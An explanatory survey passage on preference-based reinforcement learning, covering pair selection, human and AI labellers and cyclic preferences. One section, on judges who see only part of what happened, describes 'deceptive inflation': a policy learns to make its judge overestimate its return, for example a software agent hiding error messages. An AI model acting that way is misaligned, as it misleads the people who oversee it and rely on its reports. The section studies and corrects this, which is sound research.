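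Active selection isn't always worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared it with random selection on language models, using DPO with fresh responses from the current model and the same number of preference judgements for each method, and found that random selection was hard to beat. A capable model may already produce varied, relevant responses, which leaves less for careful selection to improve.

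### Changing the environment as well as the pair

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new behaviours to compare instead of selecting from existing ones. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a reward function, samples several sets of weights that differ widely, and works out the best behaviour for each set. It then shows the person the pair with the highest expected information. These pairs are called *counterfactual* because each behaviour shows what the robot would do if a particular guess about the person were true. On the grid, the guesses w = 1 and w = 3 produce routes A and B. No guess produces attempt C, so the program never asks about it.

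The program also changes the environment. On the original grid, B is two steps longer than A, so the pair is a tie at w = 2 and is less useful for telling larger values of w apart. Labellers choose B 73% of the time if w is 3 and 95% if w is 5. If a wall makes B four steps longer than A, they choose B 27% and 73% of the time, a much wider gap.

Tung and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. With ten simulated users, the correlation reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for navigating streets. It passed 0.95 after 4 questions in the spacecraft task and 10 in the coffee task. It levelled off at about 0.6 for a method that kept the environment fixed and varied the best behaviour under its current reward estimate.

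Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each method. The table shows median correlations.

| Method | Table task | Street navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead over random behaviour on the table task wasn't statistically significant. In simulation, random behaviour in random environments was competitive at street navigation, partly because its routes didn't have to reach the goal and so varied more. People found such routes harder to interpret, a problem that tests with simulated users can't detect.

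The experimenters told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned goal. CRED also learns a weighted sum of features the designer chose, and a separate program then finds a policy. A direct method could train on the same pairs, but it could not generate them as CRED does, because it has no distribution over reward weights.

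### Building the pair where the run went wrong

Another approach, used in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026), is to search failed runs for steps where a different action would have led to success, and to build the pairs at those steps. On the grid, that means returning the robot to the fork, trying the other turn and checking the result. The method requires an environment that can be reset and a reliable test of success.

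*AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies navigators that follow written directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings. During each run, a second model, the monitor, checks whether the navigator's progress still matches the directions. When the monitor flags the navigator as lost, a person gives a correction, either a turn or a point to head for. The program then returns to the last moment the monitor classed as on track. The correction supplies the preferred decision at that moment, and the navigator's own choice is the rejected one.

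Both decisions start from the same state, with the same directions, visual history and current view. The loss averages log-probabilities to handle unequal lengths, and it covers only the corrected decision, so it leaves the good moves elsewhere in the run untouched. An extra term raises the probability of the preferred decision, so the policy can't satisfy the loss merely by making the rejected one less likely.

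Liu and colleagues tested the trained navigator without human help. Its success rate rose from 52.9% to 55.0%. Additional imitation training, a control for the effect of extra data, reached 53.4%, so the comparisons added about 1.6 percentage points. The navigator followed the reference paths slightly less closely than before.

The monitor's accuracy limits how well this can work. In a separate test, it detected 63% of the moments when a navigator was lost, and 44% of its alarms were false. The person also has to know the right move, which an ordinary comparison doesn't require.

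### Learning from unlabelled behaviour first

A robot can also learn a lot before anyone states a preference. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train a program on recordings with no rewards or preferences. For each action, the program learns which states the robot is likely to visit later. On the grid, it would learn that one turn at the fork leads through the puddle and the other around it, but not which is better.

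This training also produces a family of policies, each identified by a list of a few hundred numbers. The method then uses the verdicts for a smaller task, finding the list that best matches the preferred segments and differs from the rejected ones. It needs no separate reward model, although each list corresponds to a reward. A final stage adjusts the networks and the list together.

On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, a program labelled the pairs using a hidden reward. Cutting the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. At the drone annotator's pace, that would cut labelling time from more than nine hours to less than one. With 2,000 pairs, the method averaged 847 on these tasks, compared with 631 for the best earlier preference-based method. On two datasets labelled by people, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the method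 scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for An and colleagues' method.

Pretraining can't make up for behaviour that is missing from the recordings. In another set of tasks, a moving point had to reach one of four corners. Yang and colleagues' method scored 927 for the top-left corner and 6 for the bottom-right. They attribute the failure mainly to the point rarely entering that part of the space in the recordings, and to short segments that gave little information about it. None of the five earlier preference-based methods scored above 79 for the bottom-right corner either.

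## Who or what gives the verdicts, and by what standard?

Once the designer has chosen the pairs, a labeller decides which behaviour in each pair is better. Labellers can disagree about the same pair, and one person may answer differently when the question changes. The designer therefore also has to choose the labeller and the standard, which can involve the same decisions as writing a reward by hand.

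### When a labelling rule is a reward

Suppose a program labels attempts on the grid by following a written rule that lists criteria in order of importance. Each criterion counts only if the attempts tie on all earlier ones. Each rule below ranks A, B and C as the original reward does for some range of w, the penalty for a wet square.

| Labelling rule | Ranking, best first | Values of w that give the same ranking |
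|---|---|---|
| Arrival first, then fewer steps | A, B, C | Below 2 |
| Arrival, then dryness, then fewer steps | B, A, C | Between 2 and 46 |
| Dryness first, then arrival | B, C, A | Above 46 |

Under the third rule, wandering for 40 steps and never reaching the goal ranks above reaching it through one wet square. A designer could easily write "dryness first" without noticing this.

The second rule is also stricter than it looks, because it ranks every dry route that arrives above route A, even one that takes all 40 steps. Under the original reward with w = 3, route B beats A, but a dry detour of 8 steps has a return of 2, below A's 3. The original reward matches the rule only if w is above 36. Without writing down any number, the designer has therefore accepted up to 36 extra steps to avoid one wet square.

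If no attempt lasts more than 40 steps, a reward of −1 per step, −40 per wet square and +2,000 for arriving ranks all possible attempts, not just these, in the same order as the second rule. More generally, a score can reproduce any rule that ranks a finite set of attempts without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A rule still has advantages over a reward. The designer doesn't have to tune weights or decide when to give rewards, and can check the rule on complete attempts. A program that follows the second rule would never rank pacing back and forth above reaching the goal. The bonus for steps towards the goal led to that mistake.

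But a rule also discards how much better one option is than the other. A program that follows it picks B over A every time, whether B is slightly or much better, so DPO treats both cases the same.

### Verdicts from an automaton

In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) built an automatic labeller for tasks with several stages. It is a deterministic finite automaton, a set of stages with fixed rules for moving between them. In one task, an agent on a 7×7 grid must find a key, open a chest to get a sword, pick up a shield and then defeat a dragon. The automaton records which of these subgoals the agent has completed in the right order.

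The simpler of two labelling formulas gives each attempt a score:

score = w_s × (subgoals completed) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

The attempt with the higher score wins the comparison. For example, if w_s is 20 and w_d is 1, an attempt that completes two subgoals and stops five squares from the third scores 35. It beats an attempt that completes one subgoal and stops one square from the second, which scores 19.

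Alinejad and colleagues argue that this score is not a reward, because training uses only the order of the attempts and never adds the score to a return. Using only the order saves some tuning. Distances on a 7×7 grid are at most 12, so every w_s more than 12 times w_d gives the same verdicts. But the score is still a weighted sum of features that a designer chose. It has no term for time, so two attempts that complete the task tie even if one is much slower.

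The other formula adds up the values of the automaton's transitions. These values come from a second agent, which learned the same task in a simpler environment by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its training records include a reward for every step, so the process uses a numerical reward at an earlier stage.

RLAF is an indirect method. Alinejad and colleagues first train a reward network so that the preferred attempt has the higher return by a fixed margin, then train the policy on that reward with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The reward network also receives the automaton's current stage, because the agent's square doesn't show whether the agent has already found the key.

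The RLAF paper reports better results than traditional reward engineering and than methods that turn the automaton directly into a reward. Its proof that the method finds a nearly optimal policy assumes that some return function is consistent with every verdict the automaton gives. The case for RLAF is therefore that a reward is easier to specify by ranking attempts than by choosing its numbers.

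### What do people judge by?

People seldom judge by a written rule, so the designer has to guess what standard they use. Most methods assume that people compare summed reward, while CPL assumes that they compare regret, the reward lost by departing from the best possible behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested both assumptions on people in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

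The participants, recruited online, compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1, roadblocks cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. The researchers taught these values through instructions and practice games, then showed each participant 40 to 50 pairs of paths. Participants could prefer either path, call them equal or say they couldn't tell.

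The researchers removed participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 verdicts from 50 people.

The summed-reward and regret accounts of judgement differ most when a clip ends before the consequences occur. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall with a car that avoids a crash by scraping along a wall. The first car has the higher summed reward because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the second has the lower regret because it did the best it could from a bad starting position.

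To compare the accounts, the researchers measured how well each predicted verdicts that they had held back. Lower losses are better.

| Account of judgement | Loss | Approximate probability given to a person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither predicts individual verdicts well. There is more direct evidence that among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the path that left the van in a better position. Summed reward can't explain this preference, which showed correlations of about 0.3.

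The researchers then split the verdicts into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With about 181 verdicts or more, regret and summed reward both always led to a nearly optimal policy, although regret usually gave a slightly higher return. With about 18 to 91 verdicts, regret led to a nearly optimal policy more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help summed reward, because without that batch it produced policies worse than moving at random.

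This experiment tests the preference signal rather than direct training, because the program fitted a reward with six weights and then computed the best policy for it. The result still supports CPL's assumption about labellers, which Hejna and colleagues had tested only with verdicts from a program. The support is limited because participants judged by dollar values that the researchers had taught them. Every move also had a predictable result, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would ignore luck, as the regret account requires.

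### Changing how people judge

Knox and colleagues suspected that training or a different interface could push people towards either standard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to make people's verdicts fit the algorithm rather than changing the algorithm.

They tried three main interventions. In the first, participants saw each path's summed reward or regret while they chose. This shows how far people can be influenced, but it wouldn't work in practice, because the designer would already need to know the reward.

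In the second, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. They called summed reward the "score so far". To teach regret, they used the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. In the final comparisons, they asked participants directly which path had the higher value. In one version, participants learned the standard in the delivery game and applied it to a spaceship game with different rewards.

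The third intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Some participants instead chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", a wording meant to encourage them to judge by summed reward. Others chose the path that "reflects better decision-making", which was meant to encourage them to judge by regret.

The table shows how often people's verdicts matched those of a judge who applied the intended standard without error. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second for the group that received the intervention.

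| Intervention | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the quantity | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then switching games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training clearly works, at least within one game, and wording can also have an effect. But most of the groups were very small. The researchers' significance tests also probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because they compared individual verdicts and each person gave about 50.

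Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these interventions improve the data without changing what people want. On this view, a person has an underlying reward function, and the intervention affects only how they turn it into a verdict. If the verdicts fit the algorithm's assumption better, the algorithm should recover the reward more accurately. In most of the comparisons, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal policies more often. Asking people without an intervention isn't neutral either, since someone who answers "Which path do you prefer?" still has to choose a standard, and the designer doesn't know which one they chose.

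The opposing argument is that the interface partly creates the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats these verdicts as survey responses rather than observations of stable preferences. In the delivery game, the researchers knew the correct reward because they had taught it to participants. When people judge by their own goals, the designer has no known reward to check against and can't easily tell whether training them has clarified their judgement or replaced it.

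The participants' own opinions strengthen this objection. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those taught to use summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. Yet both groups followed their rules about equally often. Every intervention also moved people more towards summed reward, the standard they agreed with less, than towards regret, partly because their preferences were already close to regret.

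Data that fits the algorithm's assumption more closely can even be less useful. The program learned worse rewards from people trained to use summed reward than from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity described earlier, which means that comparisons of summed reward may not reveal whether the van should reach its destination at all. The control group's verdicts probably contained more information about this, because that group also considered where each path led.

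Teaching regret is easier to defend, but it is more demanding for people. Participants who learned regret and then a second game found it harder to focus than those taught summed reward, and their verdicts matched regret no better than the control group's.

Another version of the game tested judgements about luck by adding tunnels that moved the van to a random exit. Asking about "better decision-making" didn't improve the match with regret, which was 61.2%, compared with 65.9% in the control group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A question designed to draw attention to the van's final position unexpectedly made the verdicts more probable under the regret model. A designer who wants people to ignore luck therefore can't assume that a sensible-sounding question will get them to do so.

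Designers can also ask people to explain their standard. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road navigation and reasons for them, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons.

Agents trained on the sum of the learned reward and a hand-written one reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of attempts, compared with 67.5% for agents trained on the hand-written reward alone. The learned reward reflects both the choices and the reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. On the grid, a reason could show whether a labeller preferred B to A because of the puddle or because of another square that only A visits.

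### AI models as judges

An AI model can label far more pairs than a person, at much lower cost. Language models usually judge an attempt from text, such as a list of states and actions, while vision-language models use images or video. Their accuracy depends partly on the standard they have to apply.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* that modern language models in a pilot study could identify the preferred attempt in tasks used to test agents that adapt without retraining. Their training method doesn't depend on AI labellers, but they consider AI labelling a promising way to reduce the cost of human labelling.

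Judgements about style can be harder than judgements about distance. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could match navigation paths to written preferences. Qwen2.5-VL was right in 74.4% of 90 cases about distance from objects and 63.9% of 36 cases about path style. On the grid, it might therefore judge "keep away from the puddle" more accurately than "move smoothly".

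With enough information, a model can come close to human agreement. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) gave a vision-language model video and numerical data from racing agents' runs, then compared its choices between the agents with those of ten people who knew the game. The model agreed with the people almost as often as they agreed with one another, which is about the best any judge could do given their disagreements.

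Smaller models can make much cruder mistakes. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small vision-language models compared images from robot tasks. In four robot-arm environments, at least 80% of their labels favoured whichever image came second. Always choosing the second image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The models beat this baseline on most tasks, but on some their accuracy was close to chance.

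A simple defence is to ask about each pair several times, changing the order. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this separately with a language model and a vision-language model, then takes a majority vote for each. It uses both because a language model reading a list of numbers may misjudge where objects are relative to each other, while a vision-language model looking at a few frames may miss changes in timing.

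If the two models disagree, PRIMT weights their verdicts by how confident each model is and how the attempts differ. It gives more weight to the vision-language model when the attempts look very different, and to the language model when their patterns of movement differ. If neither model is confident, PRIMT records no preference. Giving text and images to a single model in one request worked poorly.

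This combination produced more accurate labels than judging from images alone, and the trained robots often performed about as well as robots trained on verdicts from an expert-designed reward. However, Wang and colleagues used that same reward to decide which labels were correct, so their accuracy figures measure how well the AI judges reproduced a hand-written standard. PRIMT also trains a reward model before it trains the policy.

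Some AI judges are more lenient than others, and comparisons can remove this source of disagreement. *LIME* (2026) had four vision-language models decide whether the same navigation attempts had succeeded. For one navigation method, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 21.9% of attempts successful, while Qwen3-VL-8B judged 56.7% successful. A judge that is equally lenient towards both attempts in a pair can still choose the better one.

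But a judge isn't always equally lenient toward every method. All four judges ranked the same navigation method first, but they disagreed about second place. Gemini gave one method 24.5% and another 21.9%, while the other three judges ranked those two in the opposite order. These results compare whole methods, not individual pairs, but they suggest that changing the judge matters most when two behaviours are close. Active selection tends to choose such pairs.

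AI verdicts can also train a policy directly. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a vision-language model chose between possible paths for a self-driving car, and DPO used its choices as preference pairs. Before this training, the paths the model chose scored only 0.96% higher on a measure based on human ratings, although they were 7.79% closer to the path people liked most. DPO training produced a much larger improvement in the human-based score. A judge with a small advantage can therefore provide a useful training signal if it tends to pick the better option across many pairs.

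### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can apply the right standard and still give the wrong verdict because it doesn't see all of the behaviour. AI judges are often deliberately shown only part of it. For example, *VLM-AR3L* (2026) limits each comparison to two single images because vision-language models are less reliable when they judge video or several images at once.

On the grid, the final images of routes A and B both show the robot at the goal and are identical. A judge who sees only the final images can tell that C failed, but can't compare A and B on dryness or number of steps. Whatever instructions the judge receives, the verdicts in practice depend only on whether the robot reached the goal.

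*Robometer* (2026) compared a model trained to judge robot videos with a prompted vision-language model that saw only final frames. On pairs of attempts of different quality, the trained model's accuracy was 27.0% higher on average. Some of this advantage came from seeing the whole attempt and some from the extra training, but the comparison doesn't show how much came from each.

People have the same problem when a robot works out of view or a software agent runs commands in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a policy learns from such judges. They assume that a judge considers everything that could have happened, given what they saw, and estimates the return as

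apparent return = Σ (probability the judge gives to each possible attempt × its return)

The judge then chooses between apparent returns according to the Bradley–Terry model. With enough comparisons, the two-stage method finds the policy with the highest average apparent return, which may not have the highest true return.

Suppose a camera covers the whole grid except the puddle, and w is 3. The judge sees route A pass through one hidden square and thinks there is a 20% chance that the square is wet, so A's apparent return is 6 − 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, although its true return is 3. Route B is fully visible and has a return of 4. A judge who saw everything would prefer B 73% of the time, but this judge prefers A about 80% of the time, so the robot learns to drive through the puddle.

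Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where a policy makes the judge overestimate its return more than the truly best policy would. The policy doesn't have to intend to deceive. In their example, an agent that installs software can hide error messages, and training rewards it for doing so if the user assumes that no message means no error.

The opposite mistake is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true return to avoid being underestimated. Suppose the hidden square has dried out, but the judge still thinks there is a 90% chance that it is wet. Route A has a true return of 6 but an apparent return of 6 − 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, so the robot learns to take route B, using two extra steps to show the judge that it stayed dry. A software agent might similarly fill its output with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the work.

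Lang and colleagues prove that if a given attempt always looks the same to the judge, a policy that has the best apparent return but isn't truly the best must show at least one of these two faults. Their analysis concerns methods that first learn a return, but leaving out the reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because the error is already in the verdicts. In the first example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO would learn to take route A at the fork 80% of the time.

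If the designer knows what the judge believes, the program can correct for it. In the first example, an 80% preference for A means that its apparent return is 1.4 higher than B's. The program can therefore solve

(6 − 0.2w) − 4 = 1.4

and recover w = 3. The correct reward then favours route B, even though most of the verdicts favoured A. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that modelling the judge's limited view in this way can improve the policy.

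The correction requires a fairly accurate estimate of the judge's belief. If the program assumes the judge thought there was a 30% chance of a wet square, it infers w = 2, which makes the routes equally good. If it assumes 10%, it infers w = 6. Lang and colleagues also show that the verdicts sometimes contain too little information to identify the best policy, even when the program has the judge's exact belief. For example, if the judge is certain that the hidden square is dry, w has no effect on any comparison of A and B. More verdicts on that pair wouldn't help, so the designer would have to let the judge see the puddle.

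## Can comparisons express goals that no reward function can?

A score can reproduce any labelling rule that ranks attempts without cycles. Some sensible ways of judging produce cycles, which no reward function can reproduce.

Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Ranking by a single score guarantees this, because if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, then X scores higher than Z. A judge who ranks options this way, including one who follows the Bradley–Terry model, therefore can't have cyclic preferences, apart from random errors.

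### Better on two counts out of three

Suppose a robot can cross a room in three ways, which a judge ranks on accuracy of position, speed and stability.

| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Fast | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Steady | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The judge compares behaviours on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Fast beats Precise on speed and stability. Precise beats Steady on position and speed. Steady beats Fast on position and stability, which completes a cycle. A reward function would have to score Fast above Precise, Precise above Steady and Steady above Fast, which is impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of example to work by K. O. May in 1954.

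The same table shows how a group can produce a cycle when none of its members does. Suppose three judges each care about a single column. From best to worst, the first ranks the behaviours Precise, Steady, Fast, the second Fast, Precise, Steady, and the third Steady, Fast, Precise. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three judges prefer Fast to Precise, two prefer Precise to Steady, and two prefer Steady to Fast. This result, known as Condorcet's paradox, matters for training because large datasets usually pool many people's judgments. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a population's preferences are unlikely to be transitive even if every individual's are.

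If a designer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, all three behaviours get the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for every pair instead of the true 67%, and more data won't correct the error. If the dataset has twice as many comparisons of Fast with Precise as of each other pair, the best fit scores Fast 0.13 above Steady and 0.27 above Precise. A robot that maximises this reward always chooses Fast because of how often each pair appeared, even though two of the three judges prefer Steady to Fast.

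### What "best" means without a score

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, has a way to define the best policy without a score. A policy is a *von Neumann winner*, or minimax winner, if no rival beats it more than half the time on average. The policy may choose its behaviour at random.

Finding this policy amounts to solving a game in which two players each pick a policy, a judge compares the results, and one player's gain is the other's loss. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by switching. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, credits Gilbert and co-workers with using this game in 2015 to guarantee a randomised solution when comparisons between policies form a cycle.

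For the two-out-of-three judge, let f, p and s be the probabilities of choosing Fast, Precise and Steady.

- A rival that always plays Fast beats Precise and loses to Steady, so the policy holds its own only if s is at least p.
- A rival that always plays Precise beats Steady and loses to Fast, so f must be at least s.
- A rival that always plays Steady beats Fast and loses to Precise, so p must be at least f.

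All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the robot should choose each behaviour a third of the time. It then wins half its comparisons against any rival, including one that mixes behaviours. A robot that always chooses the same behaviour loses every comparison with one of the other two.

The mixture is less obvious if the cycle is uneven. Suppose Fast beats Precise 90% of the time, while Precise beats Steady and Steady beats Fast 60% of the time each. The equilibrium policy chooses Steady two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time.

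If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks Fast first because Fast wins the most comparisons. A robot that maximises this reward always chooses Fast and loses to Steady 60% of the time. DPO with a uniform reference policy also makes Fast the most probable choice, for any β. IPO favours Fast too, because it compares each option with a fixed mix of alternatives. Swamy and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of DPO and of the two-stage route can both differ from the minimax winner.

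Their own method has a policy play against itself. One policy can play both sides because the game is symmetric. The program compares each new attempt with 10 to 100 recent ones and uses the share of wins as a reward, which it divides equally among the attempt's steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

In a test that pooled three groups with conflicting rankings of three options, self-play found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while a continually updated reward model typically led to a policy that always chose the same one. But when a program flipped some verdicts at random, self-play did noticeably worse than the reward model in some environments, because it had no model to average out the errors. Self-play also needs a judge that is available throughout training, in practice a program or a network trained to compare pairs.

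### Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend the idea to tasks that may go on indefinitely. Their *Markov decision contest* keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting conditions of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but replaces the reward with a *preference margin*, M(z, z′), where z and z′ are each a state together with the action taken in it. The margin is positive if z is preferable to z′, and swapping the two reverses its sign.

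Let x(z) be the share of steps that a policy spends on z in the long run, and let x′(z′) be the same for a rival. The policy is optimal if, for every rival,

Σ x(z) × x′(z′) × M(z, z′) ≥ 0

where the sum covers all pairs of z and z′. In other words, if a judge compares a random moment from each policy, the average margin never favours the rival.

An ordinary reward is the special case M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′), in which the margins around any loop add up to zero. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all three margins are positive and so is their sum, so no reward function can produce this cycle.

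The size of a margin also matters when outcomes depend on luck. If margins are differences in reward, the optimal policy avoids the earlier gamble, which usually gives the better outcome but has a lower average reward. The optimal policy takes the gamble if each margin is instead the probability that labellers prefer one outcome to the other, minus one half. When labellers' verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, Colaço Carr and colleagues recommend recovering the reward differences first.

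### Why the policy needs no memory

A robot could satisfy the even cycle by rotating through Fast, Precise and Steady in order, but it would have to remember what it did last. It could also choose among the three at random with equal probability, which needs no memory and uses each one equally often in the long run. Optimality depends only on these long-run shares, so the two policies do equally well against every rival policy.

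Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some memoryless policy is always optimal in contests that meet a standard condition. Under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the robot must end up in a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts. To copy the shares of a policy with memory, the robot takes each action in a state with probability

x(state, action) / (total share of steps spent in that state)

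The simplification ignores the order of events unless the state records it. Suppose a judge of the grid robot minds the first wet square but not the second, since the robot is already wet. These preferences contain no cycle, and a score for whole attempts can represent them, but a fixed penalty per wet square can't. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) sets out a condition these preferences violate, *additivity*, which requires that replacing the start of an attempt with another that reaches the same state change the attempt's value by the same amount, whatever follows. A contest doesn't solve this problem, because it also compares single moments. To capture the judge's preferences, the designer would have to add "already wet" to the state.

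### Finding the policy

One way to solve the game is to list every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then find the best mixture of them. On a 5×5 grid with four moves, there are 4²⁵ such policies, which is more than 10¹⁵. Xu, Wang and colleagues had left von Neumann winners aside for this reason in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*.

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the list by working with the shares x directly. A set of shares is achievable if the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it, a condition that takes one equation per state. The game then becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with 126 variables and 226 constraints for the 5×5 grid. The time to solve it exactly grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, as it does for an ordinary reward.

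Hedged Policy Iteration is an algorithm proposed for larger problems. Each iteration measures how the current policy divides its time, then estimates whether each action leads to moments preferable to the policy's typical ones. It multiplies the action's probability by an exponential of this estimate. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep switching to whichever behaviour beats its current one, so the algorithm returns a policy that divides its time according to the average over all iterations.

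After K iterations, the largest average margin that any rival can achieve is at most

4 × M_max × τ × √(log(number of actions) / K)

M_max is the largest possible margin, and τ is larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The guarantee also requires that the robot doesn't visit states in a fixed rhythm.

### Thirteen simulated tasks

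Colaço Carr and colleagues compared how quickly neural-network versions of the algorithm and the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues learned on 13 simulated control tasks. Attempts lasted up to 2,048 steps, and there were ten training runs per task.

| Algorithm | 11 standard tasks: faster than self-play | 11 standard tasks: slower than self-play | 2 cyclic tasks: faster than self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
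| Hedged Policy Iteration | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Version with clipped updates | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The table counts only statistically clear differences. In one task with cyclic preferences, a robot arm had to move its fingertip in a circle, because the position just ahead was always preferred to the current one. In the other, a walking robot was judged on height, speed and stability. Height was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the ideal policy spent a third of its time on each. As the policies improved with training, their behaviour moved closer to these ideals.

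The 11 standard tasks don't test cyclic goals, because their margins were differences in the tasks' own rewards, which determine the reward up to a constant. Much of the algorithm's lead probably comes from more detailed feedback, since the algorithm receives a margin for every step, whereas self-play spreads one result across a whole attempt. When the experimenters averaged the feedback over longer stretches, performance fell in most environments.

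The lead remained when the program had to learn the margins from 100,000 comparisons. In that setting, the clipped version was faster on seven standard tasks and slower on one, and both versions still led on the cyclic tasks. However, programs supplied all the preferences. The experiments show that a robot can satisfy a cycle of preferences written by an experimenter, but they don't show how often people's judgments contain a cycle worth satisfying.

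### When the judge won't choose

A single score also assumes *completeness*, meaning that a judge can rank any two options or call them equal. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where a judge can prefer either attempt, call the two equally good or call them *incomparable*. They study cases where attempts are incomparable because objectives conflict, such as speed and safety, though a judge may also give this answer because the question is unclear.

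Slightly improving one of two options can show whether a judge considers them tied or incomparable. In the grid, routes A and B have equal returns if a wet square has a penalty of 2. If B becomes one step shorter, a judge who considered the routes tied will prefer B, but a judge who can't weigh speed against dryness will still decline to choose. No single score can represent the second judge's preferences, because A would have to score the same as both versions of B, even though the shorter version is clearly better than the original.

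Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people declined to compare. Drago and colleagues treat the refusal as information about which objectives conflict. They also cite an experiment in which people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to pick.

The model scores each attempt separately on each objective and computes the differences between two attempts' scores. The judge is more likely to prefer one attempt when the differences all favor it, and more likely to say "incomparable" when the differences are widely spread. Suppose attempt A scores 2 points better than attempt B on speed but 3 points worse on dryness. With plausible settings, the judge has a 60% chance of saying "incomparable", 17% of preferring B, 17% of calling a tie and 6% of preferring A. If A were 2 points better on both objectives, the judge would have a 73% chance of preferring it.

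Richer verdicts make learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four verdicts sensibly has a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The verdicts may also fail to separate the objectives. On a 5×5 grid, a program gave 5,000 verdicts based on two objectives, reaching a target and reaching the top row, and the method recovered both rewards well. When the experimenters added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the method included part of the obstacle penalty in the other two rewards.

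The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance. The result is a set of policies that trade off the objectives in different ways, and someone still has to pick one. That choice is much like setting w in the hand-written reward, except that the person can see how each policy behaves before choosing.

### Should a robot satisfy a cycle?

Most direct methods can't use this extra expressive power. DPO and CPL both model preferences with a single score, so training treats a cycle as noise. Methods that can represent cycles usually solve a two-player game instead of fitting a single score. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) seeks the von Neumann winner for language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) sets up a similar game for diffusion models that penalizes both players for moving away from a reference policy.

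Treating a cycle as noise is often right. If three behaviours are equally good and a labeller picks at random, comparing each pair once will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating the comparisons would expose this kind of error.

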